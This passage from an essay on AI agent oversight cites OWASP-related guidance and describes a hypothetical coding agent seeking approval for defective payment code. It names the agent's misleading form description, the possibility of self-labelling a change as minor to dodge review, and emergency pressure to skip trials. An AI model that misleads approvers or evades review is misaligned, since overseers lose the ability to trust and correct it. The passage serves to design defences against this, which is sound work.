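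Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines the category as abusing people's trust and their bias towards authority to get unsafe approvals or sensitive information. That is closer to automation bias than to friendship. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* points out that because the person takes the final action, the company's records show an ordinary human approval but not the agent's part in it. Keeping the agent's messages alongside each approval would help investigators see what the approver had read.

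### A change to a payment system

Suppose a coding agent at an online shop asks to deploy new code for retrying failed card payments. The code has a defect that charges some customers twice when a bank responds late. The agent has worked with the same developer for three weeks, and the developer likes the agent and would approve the change immediately. Whether the agent knows about the defect makes no difference here.

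The developer can't approve the agent's change to the payment code. Months earlier, the shop required any such change to have a day-long trial on 1% of payments, a comparison with the bank's own records, and a successful rehearsal of undoing it. The agent has 50 words on a form to describe the change, and it writes that the change improves reliability and that customers won't notice. Software adds the list of changed files and the test results, which the agent can't edit.

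The software then picks two approvers without telling the agent who they are. One is a payments engineer who always reviews this code, because the reviewer needs to know it well. The other comes from a rotating group in the finance department. The engineer reads the code, finds it tidy and approves it. The finance reviewer, who hasn't seen the engineer's decision, compares the trial with the bank's records, finds 14 customers who paid twice, and refuses approval.

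The second approval worked because the two reviewers looked at different evidence. If both had read the code, they might both have approved it. The trial could also have missed the defect, for example if banks answer late mainly at the end of the month. An opposing model might have caught the defect by checking what happens when an answer arrives after the retry, and a change to payments is important enough to justify the extra time.

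This process might take an hour of staff time and delay the change by a day, which would be too much for a spelling correction. The shop therefore needs to sort requests by risk. It should judge the risk by which files a change touches, because an agent that can describe its own change as minor can avoid the whole process.

An emergency is the hardest case. The agent might report that payments are failing and ask to skip the trial, and it might be right. The shop can decide beforehand that in an emergency any one engineer may restore the previous version of the code, but nobody may deploy new code alone. If that doesn't fix the problem, the shop will lose sales while it waits for a second approver. Its managers can weigh that loss when they write the rule, without an agent urging them to hurry.
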